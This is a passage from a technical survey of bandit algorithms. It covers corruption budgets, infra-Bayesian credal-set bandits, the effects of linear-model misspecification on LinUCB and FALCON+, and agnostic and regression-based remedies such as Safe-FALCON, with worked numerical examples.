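With a gap of 0.05, 100,000 rounds and a budget of 1,000, the logarithmic term is 230. Ignoring constants, the older bound is 2,230 and the newer one is 710. However, the older results have the advantages of holding with high probability and not requiring a single best action.

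The newer bound follows from the proof for fixed means. With corruption, the regret can fall below the sum of Δw by at most 2C, so the subtraction still works but leaves a remainder. Zimmert and Seldin subtract only a fraction λ of the regret, which gives a bound of order log T / (λΔ) + λC. Choosing the best λ gives the square root. The learner does not use λ or C.

This result guarantees logarithmic regret only if the budget grows no faster than log T. In 2014, Seldin and Slivkins studied a different kind of contamination, in which the opponent may alter a small fixed fraction of all observations, too few to reverse the order of the actions. They proved that regret can stay polylogarithmic (a power of log T) in that case. Zimmert and Seldin could not prove the same for Tsallis-INF, and they retracted an earlier argument that it holds.

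### Hypotheses that leave part of the environment open

A corruption budget limits how much an opponent can change the rewards, but not which rewards it can change. A designer may instead know that some features of the environment are stable and know nothing about the rest. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) develops a bandit model for this situation. In this model, a hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes, called a credal set. In each round, the learner picks an action, and an opponent then picks any distribution from that action's set. The learner knows the class of possible hypotheses but not which of them is true.

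The model belongs to a wider theory called infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian learner considers hypotheses that each give a probability to everything it might observe, and its standard guarantees assume that one of them is true. That assumption is hard to satisfy in an environment more complex than the learner. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it might specify how likely a visitor to a product page is to buy, but not how many people visit. The truth then only has to lie within the range that some hypothesis allows.

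Kosoy values an action by its lowest expected reward over its credal set. The value of the game is the highest such number that any action offers, and

regret = T × (value of the game) − (learner's expected total reward).

Suppose one action always has a mean of 0.5, while the opponent can set the other's mean anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9 in each round. The second action's worst-case mean is 0.4, so the value of the game is 0.5. A learner that always plays the first action has no regret relative to this value, even if the opponent sets the second action's mean to 0.9 in every round. Under the adversarial definition, the same learner would then have an expected regret of 0.4 per round.

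Each definition has a weakness that the other avoids. The adversarial one compares the learner's earnings with what another action would have earned from the same rewards, which makes little sense if the opponent would have reacted to that action. In an example from Lattimore and Szepesvári, the learner's first choice determines all later rewards, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if regret takes such reactions into account. Kosoy's benchmark avoids this problem because the learner can secure the value of the game however the opponent reacts. But the benchmark depends heavily on how specific the hypotheses are. If each set contains one distribution, it is the ordinary stochastic benchmark. If the sets allow every reward from 0 to 1, the value of the game is 0 and any learner meets the benchmark, whereas Exp3's guarantee is still meaningful.

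The learner also has to find out which hypothesis is true. Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, builds on UCB. She proves an upper bound on its regret for a family of hypothesis classes that resembles linear bandits, in which an action's mean reward is a weighted sum of known features. She also proves a separate bound for problems with a clear gap between the best action and the rest, and lower bounds for some special cases. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case of her model, and she notes that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of D√T for them, where D is the number of features. The worst case for her model, which leaves part of the environment open, is therefore at least as hard.

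The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a version of this work in 2025. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) extends the comparison to problems with states. Infra-Bayesian agents choose actions by their worst-case reward, so the advantage claimed in the title is to be expected. A designer would also want to know how much average reward these agents give up in exchange. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up a practical obstacle, the amount of computation robust learners need.

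## Rewards assumed to be linear in known features

UCB and Exp3 learn about an action only by playing it, so their worst-case regret over T rounds grows as about √(KT), where K is the number of actions. That is far too high for a news site with 100,000 articles to choose from. But the site has data on each article's topic, length and age, and could use these features to predict clicks on some articles from clicks on others. The most common way to do this is to assume that rewards are linear in the features.

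### Linear bandits and LinUCB

In a linear bandit, every action a has d known features, a₁ to a_d, and its mean reward is

θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θ_d a_d.

The learner has to find the d weights θ, shared by all actions, instead of K separate means. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan note in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) that news recommendation typically involves hundreds of features and a hundred to a thousand times as many articles.

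The standard algorithm is LinUCB, also called OFUL (for "optimism in the face of uncertainty"). It extends UCB to linear rewards, and each round has three steps:

1. The learner fits the weights to all past rewards by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights.
2. For each action a, it calculates a width, √(aᵀG⁻¹a), where G is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all actions x played so far.
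3. It plays the action with the highest sum of predicted reward and β times the width, where β is a constant of order √d, apart from logarithms.

The width is large if past plays give little information about the action. Suppose a film service uses two features, whether a film is a comedy and whether it is new. It has shown old comedies, with features (1, 0), 99 times and new dramas, with features (0, 1), 24 times. Their widths are 0.1 and 0.2. It has never shown a new comedy, with features (1, 1), but the width for new comedies is only √(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.22. If the average rewards were 0.5 for old comedies and 0.2 for new dramas, LinUCB would predict about 0.7 for new comedies, while UCB would have no estimate for them.

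LinUCB's regret depends on d because there are only d directions to learn about. In each round, regret is at most 2β times the width of the chosen action, as long as the true weights lie within the learner's margin of error. Playing an action with a large width reduces the widths of similar actions, so the squared widths over T rounds add up to about d log T. The widths then add up to at most about √(dT log T). Multiplying by β gives a regret of order d√T, ignoring logarithms. If the number of actions is finite, other algorithms reduce this to about √(dT).

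With d = 100 features, K = 100,000 articles and T = 1,000,000 visitors, √(KT) is 316,000, d√T is 100,000 and √(dT) is 10,000. The reductions from 316,000 depend on predicting the rewards of articles that the learner has hardly ever shown.

### One action that does not fit

Ghosh and colleagues proved that any algorithm with regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, on all linear problems with d features and T rounds has regret that grows linearly with T on some problem where a single action deviates from the linear model. Suppose an algorithm's regret on every linear problem with five features is at most 5√T, or 5,000 over a million rounds. If such a problem has one action with a mean reward of 0.5 and 1,000 actions with a mean reward of −0.5, each play of an inferior action adds 1 to the regret. The algorithm can then play the inferior actions at most 5,000 times in total on average,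 so at least one of them gets no more than five plays on average.

Raising the mean reward of that rarely played action to 1 makes it the best action. The algorithm can detect the change only by playing it. In the original problem, with probability at least 1/3, the algorithm plays this action at most 15 times and has regret of at most 15,000. With so few plays, the change in reward alters the probability of such a run by at most a factor that does not depend on T. Therefore, with some fixed probability, the algorithm still plays the previously best action in nearly all rounds and loses 0.5 each time.

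The theorem describes how fast regret grows, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of the loss over a million rounds, because the proof requires the number of actions to grow with √T and the fixed probability can be very small. Still, it applies to every algorithm that fully exploits linearity. UCB avoids the problem because it doesn't fully exploit linearity and so plays inferior actions more often, which would reveal the exceptional action. In the original problem, with a reward variance of 1, UCB's long-run formula gives about 28 plays of each inferior action and a regret of 28,000, compared with at most 5,000 for the linear algorithm.

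LinUCB can also settle on the worse of two actions, as in the earlier example of a model that fixes the ratio between two rewards. Suppose the features are 1 and 2 and the true means are −0.5 and −0.2. Any fit to these rewards gives a negative weight, so the model ranks the first action higher. LinUCB's bonus favours the second action at first, but as the bonus shrinks, LinUCB settles on the first action, which earns 0.3 less per round on average than the second.

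### Testing whether rewards are linear

Ghosh and colleagues propose a learner that tests the linear model and ignores the features if the test fails. It starts by playing d + 1 actions k times each. It fits the weights to the results of d of them and predicts a range for the reward of the other action. It compares this range with one calculated from that action's own rewards. If the two overlap, it uses LinUCB for the remaining rounds, and otherwise it uses UCB.

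The test works for "non-sparse" deviations, where a linear fit through d randomly chosen actions nearly always mispredicts another random action by at least some amount l. If only one action out of 1,000 deviates and the learner tests 21 of them, the chance that the test includes it is about 2%. The method therefore gives almost no protection against the exceptional action in the paper's theorem.

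When the deviation from linearity is non-sparse, the learner's regret is about √(KT) plus T times the probability that the test misses the deviation. Playing each action more often makes noise less likely to hide the deviation. But if the rewards of some sets of d + 1 actions happen to look linear in the features, the test can still miss the deviation however often each action is played, and regret still grows linearly in T, though with a small coefficient.

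They also tried the method on data from a Yahoo competition on ranking search results. They grouped 20,000 records into 500 clusters, treated each cluster as an action, and used its average user rating as the reward. A linear model with 50 features had an average error of 0.15, compared with an average reward of 1.13. With 70 plays per tested action, the learner correctly rejected the linear model and switched to UCB, but the test took 3,570 rounds. With 10 plays per tested action, the test took only 510 rounds, but the learner failed to detect the error and had regret as high as LinUCB's.

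The number of plays the test needs grows roughly as 1/l², so it can't detect small errors in a reasonable time. This makes it important to know how much harm a small error can do.

### Small errors everywhere

Researchers disagreed about this in the autumn of 2019. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved that a learner may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the features predict every reward to within a small ε.

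Their example is a binary tree. The learner starts at the top and goes left or right at each level. One final position gives a reward of 1, and all the others give 0. With 20 levels there are about a million final positions, and a learner without further information has to try about half of them on average to find the reward.

Each final position has a feature vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors are almost at right angles. If the learner uses the feature vector of the rewarded position as its weights, the model predicts 1 for that position and a number between −ε and ε for every other, so a linear model exists that is accurate to within ε everywhere. But the vectors can be chosen at random before the reward is placed, so they contain no information about where it is, and the learner has to find the reward before it can find the right weights.

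The example also applies to bandits if each final position counts as an action. With K actions, it requires about 8 log K / ε² features, or about 11,000 for a million actions and an ε of 0.1. Du and colleagues stress that randomly chosen features almost always have this problem, even if the learner knows exactly where each move leads.

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, replied that earlier research seemed to imply the opposite. For bandits without noise, they proved that a learner can find an action within

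2ε(1 + √(3d log(1 + 1/(dε²))))

of the best after at most 3d log(1 + 1/(dε²)) trials. This number doesn't depend on K. With five features and an ε of 0.01, the learner gets within 0.23 of the best action after at most 114 trials, even if there are billions of actions.

The two results are compatible because they apply to different ranges of ε√d. In the example with a million actions, ε√d is about 10.5, and Van Roy and Dong's formula guarantees an action within 3.7 of the best. Any action meets that guarantee if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. They explain that a large number of features can fit any reward function fairly well by chance. If a few features fit the rewards closely, they must contain real information about them.

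Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, showed that the answer depends on how much accuracy the learner demands. For some features, finding an action within δ of the best takes at least

½ exp((d − 1)ε² / (8δ²))

trials if there are enough actions. With 1,000 features, this is about 18 trillion trials for an accuracy of 2ε, half a million for 3ε and only 74 for 5ε. At an accuracy of ε√d, the bound falls below one trial and no longer implies anything. In the other direction, they proved that for any features, a learner can come within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best action by trying roughly 4d log log d + 16 actions. With 1,000 features, that means an accuracy of 91ε after at most 7,747 trials.

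Du and colleagues' example requires the learner to find an action within ½ of the best when ε√d is far larger than ½, while the positive results guarantee an accuracy of about ε√d at best. In the published version of their paper, they call both replies notable contributions and say the new upper bounds show that their lower bound depends on ε and d in the right way.

### Why the error is multiplied by √d

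The factor √d arises when a learner measures some actions and extrapolates to others. Suppose there are 100 features, and the learner measures 100 actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The true reward of each measured action is 0.01 higher than the best linear model predicts. The learner can't detect this, so each of its 100 weights is too high by 0.01.

An action that has 0.1 of every feature also has a feature vector of length 1, but the vector points diagonally between the 100 axes. Its predicted reward is 0.1 times the sum of all the weights, so the prediction is too high by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1. This is ten times the original error of 0.01, and ten is the square root of 100, the number of features. If the true reward of the diagonal action is 0.01 below the linear model, the total error is 0.11.

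Measuring the diagonal action would correct this prediction. But with 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ diagonal actions, one for each combination of plus and minus signs, and the learner can't measure them all. Replaying the 100 measured actions doesn't help either, because it averages out random noise but not the systematic error.

Extrapolation error can be much larger if the learner measures the wrong actions. With one feature, a learner that measures an action with a feature value of 0.01 and extrapolates to one with a value of 1 multiplies its error by 100. Lattimore and colleagues avoid this with a theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960. The learner finds the smallest ellipsoid centered at the origin that contains all feature vectors, and measures actions whose vectors lie on its surface. If it measures them in the right proportions, extrapolating to any other action multiplies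 the error by at most √d.

Their bandit algorithm works in phases. In each phase, the learner plays a well-spread selection of the remaining actions, fits the weights to the results of that phase, and discards every action that looks clearly worse than the best. It then doubles the length of the phase and repeats. Over T rounds, leaving aside constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

√(dT) + ε√d T,

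or d√T + ε√d T if there are so many actions that their number no longer matters. The learner doesn't need to know ε. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case if the number of actions is about as large as T.

Supervised learning does not have the factor √d in its error. If the program's test cases come from the same distribution as its training data, its average squared error is about d/n + ε² after n examples, because diagonal actions with large errors are either rare or also appear in the training data. A bandit learner, by contrast, looks for the action with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick actions whose errors add up to an overestimate of the reward.

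Planning increases the loss further. Lattimore and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning with a simulator that can start from any state. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, the final error is of order ε√d/(1 − γ)². With γ equal to 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² multiplies the bandit error by 100.

### When it is better to ignore the features

These bounds give a rough idea of when a designer should drop the linear model. Suppose there are 100 actions and five features. Without constants and logarithms, the guarantee for UCB is 10√T, and the guarantee for a linear learner is 5√T + 2.24εT. They are equal when

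ε = 2.24/√T.

The table also shows the break-even point for the lower bound of √(dT) on estimation error, which applies because there are only 100 actions.

| Rounds T | UCB | Linear learner, ε = 0 | Break-even ε, using d√T | Break-even ε, using √(dT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 |

The features are worth using over 10,000 rounds if they predict click rates to within about two or three percentage points, but over a million rounds the predictions must be within about 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

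The calculation compares guarantees, and it probably overstates the harm from a wrong linear model when there are so few actions. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the factor √d is necessary using a problem in which one action is much better than the rest and the learner must find it. With 100 actions, their lower bound stops growing after about 50 rounds, because by then a learner could have tried half of the actions. A million rounds is more than enough to check every action individually. The linear model is most useful when there are too many actions to check, which is also when its errors are hardest to find.

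### Errors that are small compared with the gap

A wrong linear model may do no lasting harm if Δ, the gap between the best and second-best actions, is large enough. If the learner measures actions in the ideal proportions and there is no noise, each prediction is off by at most ε(1 + √d). The best action therefore still has the highest prediction if 2ε(1 + √d) is less than Δ. With five features (d = 5) and a gap of 0.1, this condition holds for ε up to about 0.015.

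*On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for noisy rewards and action sets that change from round to round. If ε is below about Δ/√d, regret is at most of order d²/Δ with high probability, however long the learner runs. Above that threshold, efficient learning is impossible in the worst case.

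Their algorithm is LinUCB, except that it adds a reward to its data only if the chosen action's width is above a threshold of about Δ/√d. Ordinary LinUCB uses every reward, so systematic errors accumulate, and the margin of error needed to cover them grows like ε√T. With the threshold, the number of rewards in the data stays limited, because each one reduces the widths of similar actions. In the remaining rounds, the chosen action's width is small enough to guarantee a regret below Δ. Every inferior action has a regret of at least Δ, so the regret in those rounds is zero.

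This version requires Δ as an input. Zhang and colleagues show that an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, achieves the same order of regret without Δ by using a series of thresholds.

The simplified threshold, Δ/√d, leaves out large constants. With five features, a gap Δ of 0.1, rewards between 0 and 1, feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, and a failure probability of 1%, the simplified threshold is 0.045, but the theorem requires an ε below about 0.00009. The gap also tends to shrink as the number of actions grows. If 1,000 actions have mean rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, Δ is 0.001, and even the simplified threshold is only 0.00045 with five features.

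### Errors that shrink near the best action

A maximum error ε treats all actions alike, although an error at a very bad action seldom matters. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, instead let the permitted error depend on how bad the action is. If r(a) is the true mean reward of action a and r* is the highest mean reward, they require a linear function f with

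|f(a) − r(a)| ≤ ρ(r* − r(a))

for every action, where ρ is less than 1. They call this gap-adjusted misspecification. With a ρ of 0.2, the model may be wrong by 0.1 for an action that is 0.5 worse than the best, but only by 0.002 for an action that is 0.01 worse. It must be exactly right for the best action. (Adding a feature that always equals 1 removes this last requirement if the model is off by the same constant everywhere.)

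The condition ensures that f and r have the same best action, because rearranging it gives

f(a) ≤ r* − (1 − ρ)(r* − r(a)),

which is below r* for every inferior action. It also limits regret. When the learner plays action a, its regret is r* − r(a). This is at most f's own gap between the best action and a, plus ρ times the regret. The true regret is therefore at most 1/(1 − ρ) times the gap according to f, and the usual analysis of LinUCB limits the sum of those gaps.

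Liu and colleagues conclude that unmodified LinUCB has regret of order √T/(1 − ρ), up to logarithms. The result requires no minimum gap, so it also covers continuous sets of actions. But systematic errors also affect the fitted weights, and to control this the proof needs ρ to be below about 1/(8d√(log T)). To show how slowly this limit falls as T grows, they note that 1/√(log T) is 0.19 for a trillion rounds. The full limit also includes the factor 8d, so with five features and the other constants set to 1, it is about 0.005. An action 0.5 worse than the best could then have an error of at most 0.0025.

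Liu and colleagues suspect that a different algorithm could handle any ρ below 1. A 2025 extension, *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, makes partial progress by eliminating actions in phases. It allows a ρ of order 1/√d, regardless of how long the learner runs.

### Large errors that leave the ranking intact

A linear model can rank the best action first even when its errors are larger than the gap, as in the example of two actions with rewards of 20 and 18 from *Bad Values but Good Behavior*. In that paper, Banerjee and Gopalan define a robust region as the set of problems where every least-squares fit ranks the truly best action first, no matter how often the learner has played each action. They prove that LinUCB and a simpler learner that explores at random have sublinear regret on these problems. Together with the 2017 theorem about the single exceptional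 action, this result shows how much regret depends on the kind of error.

Suppose a shop can offer customers a discount, send them a reminder, or do both. The features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the linear model assumes that the effects of the two measures add up. In reality the effects overlap, and the discount and the reminder each earn 0.9 per customer alone but 1.0 together. The best linear model has a maximum error of 0.27, well above the 0.1 gap between doing both and doing only one.

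Every weighted least-squares fit is a mixture of fits that match d actions exactly, so here it is enough to check three of them:

| Actions matched exactly | Prediction for discount | Prediction for reminder | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount and reminder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Discount and both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Reminder and both | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The option of doing both ranks first in each fit, and therefore in every mixture of the fits. The learner therefore makes the right choice even if it believes that reminders are almost worthless, or that doing both earns nearly twice as much as it does.

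A small change in the rewards can move the problem out of the robust region. Suppose doing both earns only 0.8 because of the extra cost, and the discount alone earns 0.95. If the shop has tried each option equally often, the fitted model predicts 0.6 for the discount, 0.55 for the reminder and 1.15 for both, so it ranks doing both first even though that is the worst option. If nearly all the data come from the discount and from doing both, the model correctly ranks the discount first. The shop can't tell in advance whether its problem is in the robust region, because that depends on how much doing both earns, which is one of the things it wants to learn.

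## A linear model with changing contexts, and the bad data it collects

When the context changes from round to round, a learner with a wrong linear model may make perfect decisions for a while and then start making mistakes, because the data from those perfect decisions lead to a worse fit. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) illustrates this in an example with two actions and a single feature.

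### A straight line fitted to a step

In each round, the context x is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Action 1 has a mean reward of 1 if x exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Action 2 always has a mean reward of 0.5. The best policy takes action 1 when x exceeds 0.5 and action 2 otherwise, and earns 0.75 per round on average. The learner assumes that each action's mean reward is a linear function of x, which is false for action 1.

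If the learner tries action 1 equally often at all values of x, the best-fitting line is 1.5x − 0.25. This line fits the rewards poorly and is off by 0.5 at the step. But it crosses 0.5, the reward of action 2, at x = 0.5, so a learner that follows it makes the best choice in every context.

Suppose the learner does so for a while and then fits a new line to the new data. It has taken action 1 only when x exceeded 0.5, where the average reward is always 1. The best line through these data is the constant 1, so the learner now takes action 1 in every round. Whenever x is below 0.5, it earns 0 instead of 0.5, so its average regret is 0.25 per round, the same as if it chose actions by tossing a coin. The data on action 1 are now evenly spread again, so the next fit returns to 1.5x − 0.25 and the cycle repeats.

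Exploration weakens this effect only if there is enough of it. If the learner still takes action 1 in 10% of the rounds with x below 0.5, the fitted line crosses 0.5 at x = 0.29, and the learner loses about 0.10 per round by following it. If the share is below about 4%, the line ranks action 1 first everywhere.

### How FALCON+ and LinUCB respond

Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated this example with FALCON+, an algorithm that Simchi-Levi and Xu published in 2020. FALCON+ has optimal regret if the model class contains the true reward function. It divides the run into epochs, each twice as long as the one before, and fits a model to the data of the previous epoch. In each round it finds the action with the highest predicted reward and gives every other action the probability

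1 / (K + γg),

where K is the number of actions and g is how far the action's prediction falls short of the highest one. The top action gets the remaining probability. The number γ increases from epoch to epoch, so the learner explores less and less. With two actions, it takes an action that looks 0.4 worse in one round out of 6 when γ is 10, and in one out of 42 when γ is 100.

The simulation had 50 runs, with normal noise of variance 1 added to the rewards. For about seven epochs the learner chose almost at random, and its fitted lines stayed close to 1.5x − 0.25. By epoch 8 it followed the line closely and had low regret. The data from epoch 8 produced a very different line, so the learner made many mistakes in epoch 9. Those mistakes produced well-spread data and a good line for epoch 10, but by then γ was even higher, and the cycle started again. Regret in individual runs swung between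 very low and very high. Averaged over all runs, regret per round first fell and later rose.

LinUCB fails differently on the same example. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* reports 100 simulated runs with less noise, in which LinUCB updated its model every 100 rounds. Its decisions were nearly optimal after a few hundred rounds, but then the model drifted away from the best line and regret per round increased.

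A short calculation suggests why one learner swings and the other drifts. If a learner takes action 1 whenever x exceeds 0.42, the line fitted to those data crosses 0.5 at about 0.42, so the learner keeps the same policy. This policy loses 0.04 per round. LinUCB fits its model to all past data, so each new batch changes the line only slightly, and the learner can settle at such a point. A learner that uses only its latest data can't stay there. If it starts with a threshold of 0.43, its next two thresholds are 0.38 and 0.48, and after that it takes action 1 everywhere.

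LinUCB's confidence intervals don't reveal the problem, because they account for noise but not for a wrong model. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* describes cases in which the best linear model has an arbitrarily small average error, yet data from the optimal policy lead LinUCB to favor a policy with high regret, with very narrow confidence intervals.

### Comparing policies instead of predicting rewards

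Agnostic algorithms make no assumption about the reward function. The designer gives the learner a set of policies, for example "take action 1 if x exceeds c" for c = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The learner estimates each policy's reward from the rounds in which it took the action that the policy recommends. It applies the same importance weighting as Exp3, so the estimate is unbiased whether rewards follow a line, a step or any other shape.

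Agarwal and colleagues presented the leading algorithm of this kind, ILTCB, in 2014. Its regret against the best of N policies is of order √(KT log N), ignoring other logarithmic factors. With the 101 thresholds above and 100,000 rounds, this is about 960, ignoring constants. A learner that takes action 1 regardless of context in half of the rounds and decides perfectly in the rest would have a regret of 12,500.

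The set of threshold policies contains the best policy, although no linear model matches the true rewards. An agnostic learner that uses this set therefore has no approximation error here. If every policy in the set were poor, the learner's regret against the best possible policy would still grow linearly.

This generality takes more computing time but doesn't worsen the regret bound. When a class of N reward models contains the truth, the best regression-based algorithms also have a regret of order √(KT log N), and N models imply at most N policies. The assumption that the class is right makes the calculation feasible. FALCON+ fits a model once per epoch, or about 17 times in 100,000 rounds, and fitting a linear model is easy. ILTCB has to search its set for the policy with the highest total estimated reward, a classification problem with no efficient exact solution in general. It has to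 repeat this search to build a mixture of policies, and a large set may require a great many searches.

A computer can check all 101 thresholds. With 20 features and ten possible weights for each, there are 10²⁰ policies, which is too many to check. The regret bound is still only about three times as high, because it depends on the logarithm of N. A shortcut called Online Cover stops after a fixed number of policies and finds each one by approximate methods. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* reports no known guarantee for it. Other algorithms that don't need a linear model divide the space of contexts into small cubes and run a separate bandit algorithm in each, but with 20 features and ten intervals per feature there would be 10²⁰ cubes.

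### Average error and maximum error

Because agnostic algorithms are hard to run, several researchers kept the regression and tried to limit the damage from a wrong model. Their guarantees depend on how they measure misspecification.

The maximum error in the step example is 0.5, because no straight line can be close to the rewards on both sides of the jump. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2020) averages over rounds instead. For a given model, it takes the largest squared error over the available actions in each round, averages these over the run, and takes the square root. The misspecification level is the lowest value that any model in the class achieves. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a worst-case average, like that of Krishnamurthy and Athey, over all ways of picking actions that depend on the context only through a model in the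 class. Both measures give 0.25 for the step example.

The difference is much larger when errors are rare. If a model is wrong only for a kind of visitor who appears once in a million rounds, and is wrong by 0.5 then, its largest error is 0.5 but its root-mean-square error is 0.0005.

With ε as the average error, both groups prove that a wrong model adds regret of order

ε√K T.

For the rare visitor and two actions, this is about 0.0007 per round if we ignore constants, whereas the same formula with the maximum error would give 0.7. In the step example, however, it is 0.35 per round, more than the 0.25 that a coin toss loses. The guarantee is therefore useless for the example that motivated it, although the algorithms may do much better there.

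### Exploring more when the model may be wrong

*Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* proposes a learner called Epsilon-FALCON, which picks actions at random in a fixed fraction p of the rounds. It keeps only the models whose squared error on this random data is close to the lowest possible, then chooses the one that best fits the rest of its data. In the step example, the constant 1 fits the data from perfect decisions exactly. But on random data for action 1, its mean squared error is 0.5 excluding noise, compared with 0.0625 for the line 1.5x − 0.25, so the learner rejects the constant once it has enough random data.

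The random rounds cost reward, so p should be small if the model is nearly right. Let b be the mean squared error of the best model on random data. Misspecification and random exploration together add regret of order

KT√(b/√p) + pT.

The best p depends on b, which the designer usually doesn't know. With the best p, the total is of order K^(4/5) b^(2/5) T. For two actions and b = 0.0001, this is 0.044 per round, while ε√K is at most 0.02.

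Foster and colleagues reach ε√K T with a more gradual kind of exploration. They start from SquareCB, an algorithm by Foster and Rakhlin that uses the same probability rule as FALCON+ but updates its predictions after every round. Let R be a limit on how much larger the learner's total squared prediction error can be than that of the best model in the class. Leaving out a smaller term, regret is at most of order

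KT/γ + γ(R + ε²T).

As γ rises, the first term falls because the learner explores less, and the second term rises because the learner relies more on predictions that may be wrong. The two terms are equal when γ = √(KT/(R + ε²T)), and the regret is then of order √(KTR) + εT√K.

A learner that expects a larger error should therefore choose a lower γ. For a linear model, R is of order d log T, which is 46 for four weights and 100,000 rounds. With two actions, the formula gives a γ of 66 if ε is 0 and 14 if ε is 0.1. The learner would take an action that looks 0.4 worse than the other in 3.5% of rounds with the higher γ and in 13% with the lower one.

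ε seems impossible to estimate without knowing the true reward function. Foster and colleagues therefore run several learners side by side, each using a different value of ε, and add a meta-algorithm that learns which one to follow. The combined learner's regret is of the same order as when ε is known, up to logarithmic factors. They also replace the probability rule with one that handles infinitely many actions with d features. For linear models, the regret is then of order d√T + ε√d T, even if the available actions change in every round. Lattimore and colleagues had proved this rate for a fixed set of actions, but left open whether it could be achieved for changing sets when ε is unknown.

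### Returning to an earlier policy

Safe-FALCON, the algorithm Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose, doesn't require a guess of ε. It relies on the fact that a misspecified model does little harm while noise causes more of the error. After n rounds, the mean squared estimation error of a linear model with d weights is roughly d/n. Until this falls below ε², the usual guarantee of FALCON+ holds almost unchanged. With ten weights and an ε of 0.01, the error takes about 100,000 rounds to fall that far. By then, regret has fallen to the order of ε√K per round, but it may rise afterwards. The algorithm only has to keep a policy from around that point, although it can't detect that point directly.

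Safe-FALCON runs FALCON+ with three additions:

1. After each epoch, the learner calculates a lower confidence limit for the average reward of the policy it has just used. It remembers the policy with the highest limit so far.
2. After 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds of each epoch, and at its end, the learner compares its total reward with the least it should have earned if the model were right.
3. If the total is too low, the learner stops updating its model and uses the remembered policy for the rest of the run.

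If the test never fails, the learner has collected nearly as much reward as the remembered policy would have, and if it fails, the learner switches to that policy. Either way, the regret is of order ε√K T plus the usual regret of FALCON+, which is about √(KdT) for a linear model. The learner needs only an ordinary regression after each epoch, and its bound avoids the extra factor of about √(log T) that comes from running several learners side by side.

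For the step example, Krishnamurthy and colleagues added a second test, of the average reward within the current epoch. A test of total reward alone reacts slowly because high rewards from good epochs offset low rewards from a bad one. In 50 simulated runs, Safe-FALCON detected the problem sometime after epoch 12, and its average regret did not rise in later epochs as it had with FALCON+.

The constants in the proof are very conservative. With a failure probability of 5%, the second test can detect a drop in reward from 0.75 to 0.5 only if the previous epoch lasted about 300,000 rounds. The learner also never resumes learning after the switch, so it incurs the remembered policy's per-round regret until the end. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest looking for algorithms that keep experimenting after they detect a problem.

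### When no learner can do better

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also prove that regression-based learners can't improve on ε√K T in the worst case. Their proof can be restated using a news site with ten articles and ten equally common kinds of reader. Each kind of reader has a different favourite article, clicks on it half the time, and never clicks on any other. The model class contains only models whose predictions don't depend on the reader.

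The best such model predicts a click rate of 5% for every article, and its average error ε is 0.15. The best policy shows each reader their favourite and gets 0.5 clicks per round. Any policy that ignores the reader gets 0.05, so the learner loses 0.45 per round, which is three times ε. With K articles instead of ten, the loss is √(K − 1) times ε.

The result covers every algorithm whose choices depend on the context only through models in the class. These include FALCON+, Thompson sampling and learners that follow their best prediction except for some random exploration. UCB algorithms don't quite fit this description, but they explore less over time and eventually follow their predictions too.

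The regret in the news example is approximation error, since no policy based on the model class does any better. In the step example, the class contains a line that leads to perfect decisions, and the regret arises only because the data the learner collects don't reveal it. The bound ε√K T has to cover both cases, so it doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the line 1.5x − 0.25. An agnostic algorithm given a set of thresholds is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best threshold in the set.

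### Drawing conclusions from the data afterwards

Many applications of contextual bandits are also experiments. After a trial of a health app, researchers may want to estimate how the effect of a reminder depends on the user's situation, with a confidence interval. A wrong model can mislead them even if the trial went well. If they fit a line to data from a perfect epoch of the step example, they will conclude that action 1 gives a reward of 1 in every context.

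Importance weighting, also called inverse probability weighting, corrects this bias. It weights each round by the inverse of the probability with which the learner chose its action, so a round with a probability of 0.01 counts a hundred times. As long as every action keeps some chance of being chosen in every context, the weighted fit approaches the line that evenly spread data would give, which here is 1.5x − 0.25.

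In *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, Guo and Xu (2025) show that weighting does not guarantee valid confidence intervals. In their example, the context is −4 or 1 with equal probability. One action has a mean reward of 1/2 and the other 1/12, whatever the context. The learner uses LinUCB and assumes that each action's reward is a multiple of the context, with no constant term. It takes each action with a probability of at least 0.01.

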